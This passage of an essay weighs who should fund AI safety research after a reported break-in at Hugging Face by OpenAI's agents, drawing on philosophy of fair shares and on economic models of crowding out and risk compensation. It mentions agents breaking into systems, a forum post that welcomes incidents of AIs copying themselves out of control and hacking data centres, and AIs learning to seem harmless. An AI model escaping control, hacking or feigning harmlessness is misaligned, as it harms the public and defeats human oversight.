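| Developer | $70m (70%) | $10m ($1bn) | $5m ($2bn) |
| Chip maker | $5m (5%) | $40m ($4bn) | $15m ($6bn) |
| Cloud company | $10m (10%) | $20m ($2bn) | $20m ($8bn) |
| Investors | $5m (5%) | $10m ($1bn) | $10m ($4bn) |
| Users | $0 (0%) | $15m ($1.5bn) | $0 ($0) |
| State | $10m (10%) | $5m ($0.5bn) | $50m ($20bn) |

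The developer owes 14 times as much under the first principle as under the last. Under the benefit principle, the chip maker pays the most. This is plausible because more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 went to computing and infrastructure, and a developer can lose money for years while its suppliers make large profits. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the state pays half the bill with taxpayers' money, and many of those taxpayers are the people the programme is supposed to protect.

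Contribution seems the right place to start, because the critic's complaint is about who creates the danger. Charging the developer first also makes some of the beneficiaries pay, since the company can pass part of its $70 million on to users through higher prices and to investors through lower returns.

Developers also have to divide the cost of safety among themselves. An OpenAI spokesperson complained that California had singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If the problem is common to all of them, other developers have good reason to help pay for research into why agents misbehave, though OpenAI should still pay for damage that its own agents did. Developers could split the research cost in proportion to the computing power each uses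 for training. But this formula would charge careful and careless companies at the same rate, and a fairer one would give a discount for a good safety record, provided that outsiders could check it.

### Safe products and public research

Most of what OpenAI did after the break-in was meant to make its own models safer. It isolated its agents more strictly, extended its monitoring and held back its largest planned run of one kind of training. Fortune reported that the new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Developers clearly should pay for this kind of work, just as a carmaker has to pay for the brakes on its own cars.

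It is less clear that AI developers owe money for public research, whose results anyone can use, including rivals that paid nothing. Nobody expects a carmaker to fund a university's study of road safety before it sells a car. But carmakers know how to make brakes, while even the leading AI labs, Weil said in 2024, "don't really know how to build safe systems right now". If a company wanted to sell cars too fast for any existing brake, it would have to help invent a better brake or not sell the cars.

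AI developers have the same choice. A company that stops building dangerous models no longer owes money for the risk that future ones would have posed, but it still owes for harm it has already done. Weil would like a company that isn't confident in a model to wait, perhaps for six months, until researchers have better tools. Waiting protects the public, but if donors pay for the tools, the company gets them free and then resumes building. A developer that plans to continue therefore owes at least part of the cost of the research it is waiting for.

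Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help the Hugging Face community "build powerful cyber defenses", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). These defenses would protect many people whom the agents had never affected, so the request wasn't for repair costs. At the end of July he said that he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI, but it was unclear whether the company would ever pay, as Novak (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*.

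OpenAI probably owes something towards these defences, because agents like its own are one reason people need them. But people also need them because of other companies' agents and human hackers, so it's hard to see why OpenAI should cover the whole cost.

The work donors fund is just as mixed. Developers clearly have a duty to pay for the methods they need to control their own models. They also owe the cost of investigations like METR's, even if it would be better for the money to go through an intermediary. But a government would need advice on how much risk to allow even if every developer were careful, so the state owes at least part of the cost of that advice.

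## If developers do not pay, must others?

If developers don't pay what they owe for safety work, either someone else pays or nobody does the work. Philosophers use the term "slack" for the part of a task that shirkers leave undone, and they have argued for decades about whether others must take it up.

The debate grew out of Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine, in which he argued that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. A man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in even if it ruins his suit, and for the same reason people in rich countries should give a great deal to famine relief. One objection is that if everyone gave £5, nobody would need to give more. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) reports Singer's reply that others' failure to give was unfortunate, but that he would still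 prevent more suffering by giving more than £5. On this view, other people's failure to give changes only how much help is still needed.

### The case for stopping at a fair share

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) objected that principles like Singer's are unfair to the people who obey them. In a passage that *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes, he asked why he should have to do more "just because others won't do what they ought to do". He proposed a "compliance condition", under which nobody owes more than they would if everybody did their part.

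Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, describes a case in which Jane and John come across two drowning children. Each could save one with little sacrifice, but John refuses. Under Murphy's condition, Jane must save one child but may leave the other to drown. Murphy accepts that result, but many philosophers don't. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, notes that refusing to do what others have left undone would often show "callous disregard" for people in dire need.

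The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska makes a different objection, that duties must depend partly on what remains to be done. Suppose ten adults should each save one of ten drowning children, and one adult easily saves all ten. If nobody's duty depended on what the others did, the other nine adults would each still have a duty to rescue a child, which is absurd because every child is already safe.

Murphy's fair-shares view still has defenders. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) points out that the view includes an account of where duties end, which arguments for taking up the slack tend to omit. This complaint is reasonable when those who fail to pay might be companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, because a donor who tried to cover their whole unpaid share could run out of money.

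L. Jonathan Cohen attacked Singer's argument in 1981 with a point about the word "let". Suppose Gail lets Henry let Irene starve. It doesn't follow that Gail let Irene starve, just as your parent's parent isn't your parent. *Cohen on responsibility* (2013), a handout for a philosophy class, sets out the argument this way and concludes that people aren't responsible for making up for others. But if Gail can feed Irene herself and doesn't, she has let Irene starve directly, whatever Henry did. A donor who could fund a missing safety test is in the same position. Cohen also worried that reliable helpers tempt others to shirk, a problem that Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, compares to a game of Chicken.

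David Miller takes a more moderate position in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He imagines that Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it, so each owes her half the cost of the repair. If Ben refuses to pay, Miller argues, Charles doesn't owe Ben's half as well. Charles may have a good reason to pay it, since Mary shouldn't suffer for her generosity, but the responsibility stays with Ben.

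Miller treats rescues in much the same way. Suppose five people could each save one of five drowning swimmers, and four of them walk away. The fifth has a duty of justice to save one swimmer, so bystanders may force him to do it, and the swimmer can complain if he doesn't. He may also have a humanitarian duty to save the others. He would be at fault for ignoring that duty, but nobody would be entitled to force him to fulfil it, and the swimmers he left couldn't claim he had wronged them.

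So Miller's rescuer usually has to go back into the water after all. Whether the duty to cover for developers is only humanitarian may not matter much to a donor deciding what to do with her own money. It matters more to a government, because taxes are compulsory. If the duty is only humanitarian, a government needs some further justification for taxing people to fulfill it, such as its duty to protect its own citizens.

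### The case for doing more

The philosopher Garrett Cullity thinks that Jane has the same reason to save the second child as the first, which is that he desperately needs help and she can easily give it. Stemplowska agrees, as long as the need is dire and the burden of helping is reasonable. She thinks unfairness between helpers can't make a reasonable burden unreasonable. She doesn't apply this to every shared task, and doubts that academics must mark the exams a lazy colleague has neglected. An AI catastrophe would create dire need, but some of what AI safety donors fund would help prevent one only indirectly. The argument supports paying for a test that could stop a dangerous release better than it supports paying for another conference.

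Fairness may also favour doing more than one's share. If John goes home instead of saving one of two drowning children, it is unfair to Jane that she has to save both, but it would be much more unfair to the second child to let him drown. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, makes this argument about people in need whom others have failed to help.

Anja Karnein argues that Jane can owe it to the child to carry out the rescue, even though this is unfair to her and John remains responsible for the rescue he refused. This answers Miller's argument about the car, because Jane can acquire a duty of her own without taking over John's.

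Finley develops the same idea and argues that shirkers commit a "double wrong", against the people they should have helped and against those who have to step in. In Finley's main example, six children are drowning, and only Smith, Jones and the narrator can help. Each can easily save two, which is a fair share, but none can save more than three. The narrator saves two, sees that the others aren't going to help, and saves a third. By then it is too late for the other three.

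| Who helps | Narrator saves | Smith saves | Jones saves | Children who drown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Narrator and Jones | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Narrator and Smith | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrator only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The narrator seems to have a fair complaint against both Smith and Jones for the extra rescue. But Jones can reply that, since Smith was never going to help, the narrator would have had to save three children even if Jones had saved three as well. So Jones can admit that she wronged the children and still deny that she added to the narrator's burden. Smith can say the same. If both defences work, the narrator can't complain about either, even though the extra burden would have disappeared if both had helped.

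Finley rejects the defence, partly by drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of voting. Everyone who votes for a winning candidate contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decided it. Similarly, Smith and Jones both contribute to the narrator's burden. Contributing isn't enough for blame, though, because a muscle spasm might make a voter mark the wrong name. Finley therefore also asks whether each person responded properly to the reasons they had for acting.

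In a second example, the narrator has swallowed poison, and Smith and Jones each hold one of the antidote's two ingredients, which are useless separately. Smith won't give his up because he likes its colour. Jones brings hers and begs him to change his mind. When the narrator dies, only Smith is to blame. If both had kept their ingredients for bad reasons, both would be to blame, although neither could have saved the narrator alone. At the pond, Jones could have done her share even though Smith wouldn't do his, but she didn't.

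AI developers could use Jones's defence too. Safety research may need so much money that if one developer started paying its full share, donors would give as much as before and the field would get more done. Each developer could then deny that it had added to donors' burden. If Finley is right, this excuse fails, and donors have a complaint against every developer that pays less than it should.

Finley extends the argument to people who can choose between several causes. Suppose Italy rescues migrants at sea, Bulgaria rescues them on land and France does nothing. Italy can complain about France, even if France would have chosen to help Bulgaria, because Italy's burden would be lighter if every country did its share of all the rescues. By similar reasoning, a developer that doesn't pay for safety may also burden people who fund bed nets. When another donor moves money from nets to alignment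 research, the remaining net funders have to make up the difference.

Finley leaves open how much people must do when others fail to do their share. Horton takes a middle view, on which the objection from fairness grows stronger as the extra sacrifice increases. If saving the second child would only get Jane's shoes wet, the objection is very weak and she must save the child. If she would lose her house, the unfairness might be enough to excuse her, even though a life is at stake. This view is more plausible than Murphy's fixed limit and gives donors a point at which they can stop.

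But Horton counts the unfairness as a reason not to save the child, in addition to the cost. Suppose the second rescue would cost Jane $10,000, which she would clearly have to pay if she were alone at the pond. On Horton's view, she might be excused because John is standing beside her and refusing to help. Karnein and Finley would have her save the child and hold the unfairness against John. They seem right, at least when lives are at stake, because John is the one who treated her unfairly.

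### When the shirker caused the danger

Most of these arguments are about people who could help with a danger they did not cause. John and Jane both found the children already in the water, but an AI developer that creates a danger is more like someone who pushed them in.

A person who pushes a child into water has the strictest duty to pull her out. But if he walks away, a passer-by still has to save her, since her need is just as great as if she had slipped. Stemplowska similarly argues that no decent person thinks strangers can ignore orphans because a murderer, rather than an illness, killed their parents.

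This also makes it less clear that Murphy's condition helps the critic. The condition limits what people owe when others neglect the duty to help, but a developer that endangers the public breaks the duty not to harm. Charities have long helped victims of crime and war, so someone who accepts the condition could still count AI risk among the problems that donors should share.

Climate ethics offers a closer comparison, because there the shirkers help to cause the harm. Hohl and Roser (2011) argue in *Stepping in for the Polluters?* that countries have a reason to make up for others' failure to cut emissions, because dangerous warming brings human rights violations, although other considerations could outweigh that reason. Schwenkenbecher, in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, argues that capable states should cut emissions by more than they would have to if everyone complied. But these states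 emit greenhouse gases themselves, so a donor who has never built or invested in an AI model has a stronger complaint about having to pay than they have about making extra cuts.

A shirker who caused the danger may also cause it again. If a man keeps throwing children into a pond, a passer-by should pull them out, but she should also try to stop him. *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney 2016) lists six ways to respond when some people don't do their part. The others can settle for a less ambitious target, take on more themselves, accept policies that harm third parties, let victims impose burdens on the shirkers, compromise other moral ideals or change the incentives so that fewer people shirk. An AI safety donor who took the last approach might fund work on laws that would make developers pay for safety research, instead of funding the research herself.

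### Claims for repayment

Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and the lifeguard wants to finish his beer and sandwich before he helps, so someone else on the beach dives in. Miller thinks the rescuer can demand compensation from the lifeguard for any costs. Finley is also open to the idea that shirkers may owe compensation to those who do their share for them. If Smith and Jones shirk and the narrator ruins a $300 watch during the third rescue, a natural solution would be for the two shirkers to pay $150 each.

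If an idle lifeguard owes compensation, someone who pushed the swimmer in must owe it too. So a donor who pays for safety work that a developer owed seems to have a claim for repayment. The amount would be hard to set because, while the lifeguard's job was clear, nobody has decided how much safety research each developer must pay for. Suppose a $10 million grant pays for $6 million of research that three developers need to control their models and $4 million of advice to governments. The donor could ask the developers for at most $6 million in total, and each would probably dispute its share.

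A developer would also have a weak case if it objected that it never agreed to repay anything, because the lifeguard never made an agreement with the rescuer either. Its case would be stronger if the research was useless, or if it could have made its models equally safe for less. A donor shouldn't be able to fund any project she likes and then charge a developer for it.

Reliable repayment would weaken the critic's complaint that AI safety takes money from the poor. If a donor spent $1 million on alignment research and recovered it three years later, she could then spend it on bed nets. Some children would catch malaria in the meantime, but most of the money would eventually reach the poor. For now, though, a donor should probably assume that she won't get the money back. Even Hugging Face, a direct victim of OpenAI's agents, had secured only talks by the end of July 2026.

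### Who comes next

Caney argues that when some people fail to meet their responsibilities, what others must do depends on how much those others have compared with what they are entitled to, and on their power and opportunities to act. He expects more of Germany than of Bangladesh, for example. It also matters whether a party helped create the danger or gained from it, because one that did has less reason to complain about paying.

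| Party | Contribution to the danger | Benefit from AI | Ability to pay | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Permit the work and often leave safety measures voluntary | Tax revenue and better public services | Very high in rich countries | Can compel developers, but often act slowly |
| Investors | Fund the work and may press for speed | Potentially very large | High for the largest | Can put pressure on managers |
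| Users | Usually very small | Small for each, large in total | Varies widely | Hard to organise |
| Donors | Usually none | Usually no more than other people | High for a few | Can act quickly, but can't compel anyone |

If developers do not pay, governments should be the first to step in, mainly because they can make developers pay. If they could do this and choose not to, they are partly responsible for the resulting shortfall. Owen (2018), in *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, describes a neighbourhood where children often get into trouble at a swimming spot. All the adults are supposed to train as lifeguards and take turns on duty. The neighbourhood could punish those who don't do their part, but it has decided not to.

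Thirty children are drowning and five equally capable lifeguards are on duty, so a fair share is six rescues each. Bert, Charlie and Doug save four each and go home. That leaves 18 children, and Owen thinks Alf and Ed must save nine each, as long as this doesn't put their own lives at unreasonable risk. Alf and Ed belong to the community that chose not to enforce the rota, and the community can't make the children suffer for that choice.

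A country that could make its AI developers pay for safety but leaves the decision to them is in a similar position. The comparison works less well for the world, because governments have very unequal power over developers. The United States can pass laws that bind OpenAI at home, while Malawi has very little power over the company. The duty therefore falls most heavily on the governments of countries where developers train their models.

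It would be fairer for a government to collect the money from developers, who have the primary duty to pay, than from taxpayers in general. Public money should cover the cost while the government arranges this, or if a developer has gone bankrupt.

The duty to pay falls next on investors and users, because they may have gained from the developer's failure to pay. Suppose a developer should spend $100 million on safety but instead uses $40 million to lower its prices and keeps $60 million as profit. Its customers and shareholders now have the money that should have gone to safety. The beneficiary-pays principle is unusually persuasive here because it is clear who gained.

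Investors should pay before users do. A large shareholder can find out what the company spends on safety and press it to spend more, while a user who saves a dollar a month on a chatbot can do almost nothing alone. Many users are also poor. In practice, millions of users can pay only through prices or taxes, so their share depends on developers and governments acting first.

Donors rank last on contribution to the risk and benefit from AI, though a donor who owns AI shares should count as an investor for that part of her fortune. On ability to pay, a billionaire donor ranks far above most users. Even if donors should be the last to bear the cost, they may need to fund safety work first, because a legislature can take years to pass a law, while a donor may be able to make a grant in weeks. If donors can recover the money afterwards, the cost can still fall on those who should bear it.

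### What a donor should do

Philosophers who disagree about whether people must take up others' slack are mostly arguing about how much people must give. But the donor the critic wants to persuade may already have decided how much to give and now be choosing where to give it. Suppose she would owe $1 million a year to good causes if everyone else did their part, but developers aren't paying for safety research.

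| View | Must she give more than $1 million? | What else follows for her |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy | No | She may still spend the $1 million on AI safety |
| Miller | Not as a duty of justice, though perhaps as a humanitarian one | She could ask developers to repay what they owed |
| Horton | Yes, if the extra cost is small enough | Her objection grows with the extra cost |
| Cullity and Stemplowska | Yes, if the need is dire and the cost reasonable | Developers' guilt is no excuse |
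| Karnein and Finley | Often, but Finley sets no amount | She has a complaint against developers |
| Owen | Yes, if she shares in a collective duty to prevent the harm | Willing funders should divide the slack according to their means |
| Singer | Yes, until she would give up something of comparable importance | She should fund whatever prevents the most harm |

None of these views forbids her to fund alignment research. Even Murphy's view limits only how much she has to give, so if she keeps to $1 million, she can spend all of it on AI safety without exceeding her fair share. A critic who thinks she should prefer bed nets needs another reason.

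Caney warns against treating climate change separately from poverty, health and development, because a policy on one can affect people's most basic interests in the others. A donor's grants also affect other causes, since money she gives to alignment research can't also buy bed nets. If she follows Singer, she should compare how much harm each gift would prevent, and the comparison would change if her grant led developers to spend less of their own money.

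## Does donated safety money let developers spend less?

Suppose a donor gives $10 million for a tool that detects when an AI model is lying. The gift could backfire in three ways. A developer that was about to build such a tool might cancel its own project (crowding out). A developer might release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would, because the tool makes the release seem safe enough (moral hazard). Or the safety research going on around a developer might make it look more responsible than it is, so that it faces less pressure from customers and lawmakers.

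Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company with no safety budget has nothing to cut, but it can still take bigger risks.

### Cohen's argument about temptation

L. Jonathan Cohen thought that a duty to make up for what shirkers don't give would create more shirkers. If everyone knows about the duty, even a man inclined to give can reason that "those with tenderer consciences than himself" (quoted in Finley) will cover whatever he withholds. He can then conclude that the hungry will get the same amount of food either way, so he may as well keep his money.

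Finley thinks the man is still to blame. But some people don't mind blame, and Finley admits to having no answer if Cohen's point is purely psychological. The philosopher Michael Ridge, whom Finley cites as opposing Cohen's claim about incentives, suggests that a shirker treats the person in need unfairly when nobody else does the shirker's share. If so, when helpers hold back to teach shirkers a lesson, the person in need bears the harm.

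Cohen's argument also applies to fewer shirkers than it may seem to. A lifeguard's presence can tempt a man to stay on the beach only if he would otherwise have gone into the water to save the drowning child. Donors can likewise replace a developer's spending only on work that the developer wants done, whether for profit or for better reasons.

Willingness to pay may sometimes encourage wrongdoing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions anecdotal evidence that bans on kidnap insurance reduced kidnapping, presumably because kidnappers expected fewer ransoms. But a kidnapper receives the ransom, while an AI developer usually just gets to use research that donors paid someone else to do. The value of that research to the developer depends on how much it would otherwise have spent on the same work.

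### How much a gift adds

Suppose a company spends T on safety work, stopping when another dollar would earn it more elsewhere. Donors then pay for safety work worth g, and a share c of that work replaces work the company would have funded. The company's spending falls to T − cg, so the total becomes T + (1 − c)g, and the gift increases safety work by (1 − c)g.

If T is $300 million and donors give $100 million, the results are as follows.

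| c | Company spends | Donors spend | Total | Added by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300m | $100m | $400m | $100m |
| 0.3 | $270m | $100m | $370m | $70m |
| 1 | $200m | $100m | $300m | $0 |

If developers cut their own safety spending by 30 cents for each dollar donated (c = 0.3), donors pay about $1.43 for each extra dollar of safety work. This may not change what a donor should do. If she thinks a dollar of safety work does twice as much good as a dollar of bed nets, her gift does 1.4 times as much good as spending the same money on nets. The two do equal good when c is 0.5. When c is 1, her $100 million gift adds no safety work and in effect goes to the company.

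The company can also do harm with the money it saves. Suppose it spends the savings on more powerful models, and each dollar spent this way undoes 20 cents' worth of safety work. When c is 0.3, the company saves $30 million, so the benefit of the gift falls from $70 million to $64 million. When c is 1, the gift leaves the world $20 million worse off.

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) explains that the value of c also depends on whether the company or its donors act first. If the company sets its budget and donors then top it up, c is zero, but if donors give first, the company can adjust its budget in response. In practice, companies and donors keep responding to each other after a delay, so a gift may add its full value to safety spending this year and much less once the company has planned its next budget.

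### Work that companies would fund anyway

Companies often have good commercial reasons to pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, both the agencies and the chatbot's supplier can pay for more safety training. The supplier may spend too little because it gets only part of the benefit. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more than would maximize the industry's total profit.

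Tsoy's model has no donors, but its formula for accidents suggests how donations would affect an agency's budget. The cost of accidents falls as the total amount of useful safety data rises, and each extra batch helps less than the one before. Suppose an agency would stop buying data at 1,000 examples. If a charity gives it 400 equally useful examples, the agency buys only 600, so crowding out is complete (c = 1). If the charity gives it 1,500, the agency buys none and ends up with 500 more than it would have had. Crowding out is complete only when the gift is a perfect substitute for the company's own work and smaller than what the company would have done.

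But Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, which companies have less reason to spend money on preventing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that private companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. For work on such harms, T may be close to zero, and donors can't replace spending that wouldn't have happened.

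So c is probably high for work that makes products reliable. If a coding agent sometimes deletes its customers' files, the developer will want to fix it whatever donors do. At the other extreme, developers are unlikely to commission thorough attacks on their own safety records. They would also earn little from ways of checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty, or from theory that may not be useful for ten years.

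When donors fund criticism, c could be negative. If a $1 million report shames a company into spending $3 million on repairs, the donor has added $4 million of safety work, so c is −3.

Work can also have a low c when every developer would benefit from it. Suppose a public method for monitoring agents costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but none would pay for it alone. Unless they agree to share the cost, a donor who pays for the method doesn't replace any developer spending.

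### The equilibrium argument

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that commercially useful safety work has roughly no impact, because companies would have done it anyway. Such work may even do slight harm by leaving companies more money for the race to build powerful AI, though the author thinks this effect is minor because their safety budgets are so small.

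According to the forum post, this mattered less before the Hugging Face break-in, because companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophe. The author thinks the break-in gave them much more reason to do it. In the model above, this means that T has gone up, and more of what donors fund is now work that companies would pay for themselves.

The author gives no spending figures to support this claim. OpenAI's costly new controls are consistent with it, but a company's response to its own accident doesn't show that its rivals have raised their budgets or that the change will last.

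The author also describes a feedback loop that works like a thermostat. Accidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who put more effort into safety. Accidents then become less frequent, the alarm fades and the effort falls again. On this view, a gift can add safety work at first and still achieve nothing in the long run, because it prevents the accidents that would have made others act.

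The forum post's author would therefore welcome more warning signs, including an incident in which AIs copied themselves out of a company's control and hacked data centres before people contained them. The author would also rather companies didn't use some methods of controlling AIs while AIs are still too weak to take over the world, since these methods could hide the problem. The author thinks donors should instead favour political advocacy, ways of verifying treaties, and ambitious alignment research that companies won't do.

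The author raises several objections. The thermostat is slow and jerky, and people may relax because an AI has learned to seem harmless. Researchers who want to prevent catastrophe may do better work than a company that only wants to avoid embarrassment, and some companies may spend more on safety than profit requires. Donations for advocacy may also lead technology companies to lobby more. The author replies that the lobbying would at least cost the companies money and probably wouldn't cancel out all of the donors' progress.

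The thermostat effect may also be weaker than the author thinks, because safety measures can outlast the alarm that led to them. Once a company has built a monitoring system, it may keep using it for years. Letting a preventable accident happen in the hope of a new law is also morally wrong, like leaving a child in a pond so that the council will build a fence. The people the accident would hurt haven't agreed to this, and nobody can promise that it would stay small. The argument gives donors a good reason to look for neglected work, but not to withhold a safeguard that would work.

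### Safer models and bigger risks

Even if donations don't replace any of a company's own safety spending, the company may respond to better safety research by taking more risk. Economists often trace this idea to Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell acknowledges that many later studies found little or no such effect. But drivers would surely take more care if a metal spike on the steering wheel made crashes much more deadly.

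To isolate the effect, Trammell imagines an AI company that does no safety work of its own. Outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and the company then decides how capable to make its AI, a level called C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as the AI becomes more capable and rises with more safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the company. Any other outcome is worth C + k, where k measures how much better life without the AI would be than a catastrophe. The company therefore chooses C to maximise

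e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

When S is greater than k, the company's best choice is C = S − k. Otherwise, it doesn't build the AI. For example, if k is 10, the company makes the following choices.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the company chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% |

If the company had kept C at 10, doubling the safety work from 20 to 40 would have raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%. Instead, the company triples C and the chance falls to 47%. The company accepts more danger in return for a more valuable AI, which isn't a mistake by its own standards. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes.

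But later improvements in aviation made each flight much safer. Trammell's explanation is that pilots and passengers have little to gain from reckless flying, so they don't offset the extra safety by taking more risks. This offsetting is strongest when a company has a lot to gain from going further and only the danger is holding it back.

A reader of Trammell's post objected that AI developers were showing little such restraint, so safety work had little to undo. Trammell largely agreed that this was true in 2024 but expected it could change. OpenAI has since shown some restraint by holding back a large training run after the break-in. If a donor pays for the monitoring method that lets OpenAI resume, some of the method's benefit will go into a more powerful model.

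Trammell expects companies to usually offset only part of an improvement in safety, and only after a delay. Donors can make offsetting less likely by funding tests that reveal danger, because a company that learns its model is more dangerous than it thought has a reason to slow down. Donors can also favour methods that help with models companies were about to release anyway over methods that help with models companies had thought too dangerous to release.

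### Safety in a race

The company in Trammell's model has no rivals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each company divides its computing power between performance and safety. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning, but it can also make the AI harder to keep safe. The number θ (theta) represents how much harder.

If the companies are identical, cheaper computing for all of them reduces the risk of disaster when θ is below α/β and increases it when θ is above. Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more computing. If both improve with the square root of computing power, the threshold is 1.

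For example, suppose a company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 9 to 1) and then quadruples the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its odds improve to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If θ is 1.5, they fall to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. In the second case, the company is more dangerous despite using four times as much computing for safety, because the gain in performance has made safety so much harder.

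Helping just one company can also either reduce or increase the risk. With a large enough subsidy, the company can win easily while spending heavily on safety, so the risk can become as small as the donor likes. A modest subsidy may increase the risk because rivals cut corners on safety to keep up. Even helping the more careful company can increase the risk when it is only slightly more careful than its rivals.

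Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, so there could be exceptions they didn't test. Their subsidy makes computing cheaper rather than funding safety research, so the model applies to donors mainly through crowding out. If a $100 million gift saves a developer $30 million, the developer can spend the savings on computing, as if it had received a small subsidy. But $30 million is only about 0.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025, so the effect on the race would probably be slight. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than an unconditional one.

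### Looking responsible

Donated research may also help a company's reputation, even if the company never uses the research. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10%, and a well-publicised research programme cuts it to 9%. If lawmakers believe the programme has cut it to 2%, they may drop a bill that would have cut it to 5%. The chance of a disaster would then stay at 9%, higher than if the programme had never existed and the bill had passed.

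Another reader of Trammell's post suggested addressing this problem by telling people when a project has reduced the risk by much less than they think. Donors can require the researchers they fund to publish their failures as well as their successes. They can also fund investigations of particular companies, like the one into the Hugging Face break-in. Such investigations are more likely to hurt a developer's reputation than to help it.

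### What economists have measured

Economists have mostly studied crowding out by asking whether government grants to charities reduce private donations. *Government support and charitable donations*, a review by de Wit and Bekkers, found that about two-thirds of estimates from earlier studies showed lower donations when government support was higher, and one-third showed the opposite. An extra dollar of government support was associated with an average fall of $0.64 in donations in experiments and an average rise of $0.06 in nonexperimental data.

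If AI developers reacted to donors in the same way, c would be 0.64 or −0.06. A $100 million gift would then add either $36 million or $106 million of safety work, a range too wide to help a donor much.

The reason for crowding out matters as much as its size. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 charities and estimated crowding out at about 72% (75% in the published version). Most of it happened because charities that received grants put less effort into raising money. Donors' own reaction to the grants accounted for at most 30% of it.

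In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities over periods of up to 15 years. They concluded that individuals would have given more after a government grant if the charities had kept spending the same amount on fundraising. One possible explanation is that people treat a grant as a sign that the charity is good, as Andreoni writes in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, an overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

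These results transfer poorly to AI. They describe governments displacing donors, while the critic worries about donors displacing companies. Crowding out in these studies came mainly through charities' fundraising, which has no obvious counterpart in an AI developer's decision to pay for safety. Developers' motives are different too. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* explains that people who care only about total welfare will treat government spending as a perfect substitute for their own gifts. Many donors also want to give something themselves. A company that only needs a working tool probably doesn't care who paid for it, which suggests that c could be higher for commercially useful AI research than for ordinary charity.

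Some of the Canadian pattern could still apply to AI developers. A developer might hire or fund a research group because a respected donor had already vetted it, so a grant would attract company money instead of replacing it. But economists can't fully explain the results for charities, so it is hard to know which findings would apply to developers. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reviews four theories and concludes that none adequately explains the scattered evidence.

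### What would settle the question for AI

No study has measured how much AI developers cut their safety spending, or how much extra risk they take, when donors give more. Trammell asked readers in 2024 for estimates of the extra risk, and none of the commenters had one.

It is hard to tell from single cases whether donated money lets developers spend less on safety. For example, OpenAI may have given to the Alignment Project because governments and philanthropic funders supported it, or OpenAI may have cut another safety grant to pay for the gift.

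The most direct evidence would be each developer's safety spending, broken down by project, before and after large donations. But a company's budget also changes when it has an accident, raises money or prepares a new model. To separate out the effect of donations, researchers would need a sudden change in donations caused by something unrelated to AI, such as a major donor going bankrupt.

A better method might be to compare projects that narrowly won a grant with ones that narrowly missed. Andreoni and the economist Sarah Smith used similar records to study more than 5,000 applications for British lottery grants. The Alignment Project turned down hundreds of applicants in its first round, so there should be plenty of near misses. Suppose that within two years developers had paid for work like that proposed in 30% of the near misses, but only 5% of the narrow winners. That would suggest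 a c of about 0.25 for this kind of research.

Measuring moral hazard would require records of decisions to train or release models, and only the developers have those records. A researcher could use them to check how often managers approved a riskier model because of a safety method that donors had paid for.

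## How could developers be made to pay?

If a law set a minimum that developers had to spend on safety, donations could not push their spending below it. The main American and European laws on advanced AI set no such minimum. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect staff who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

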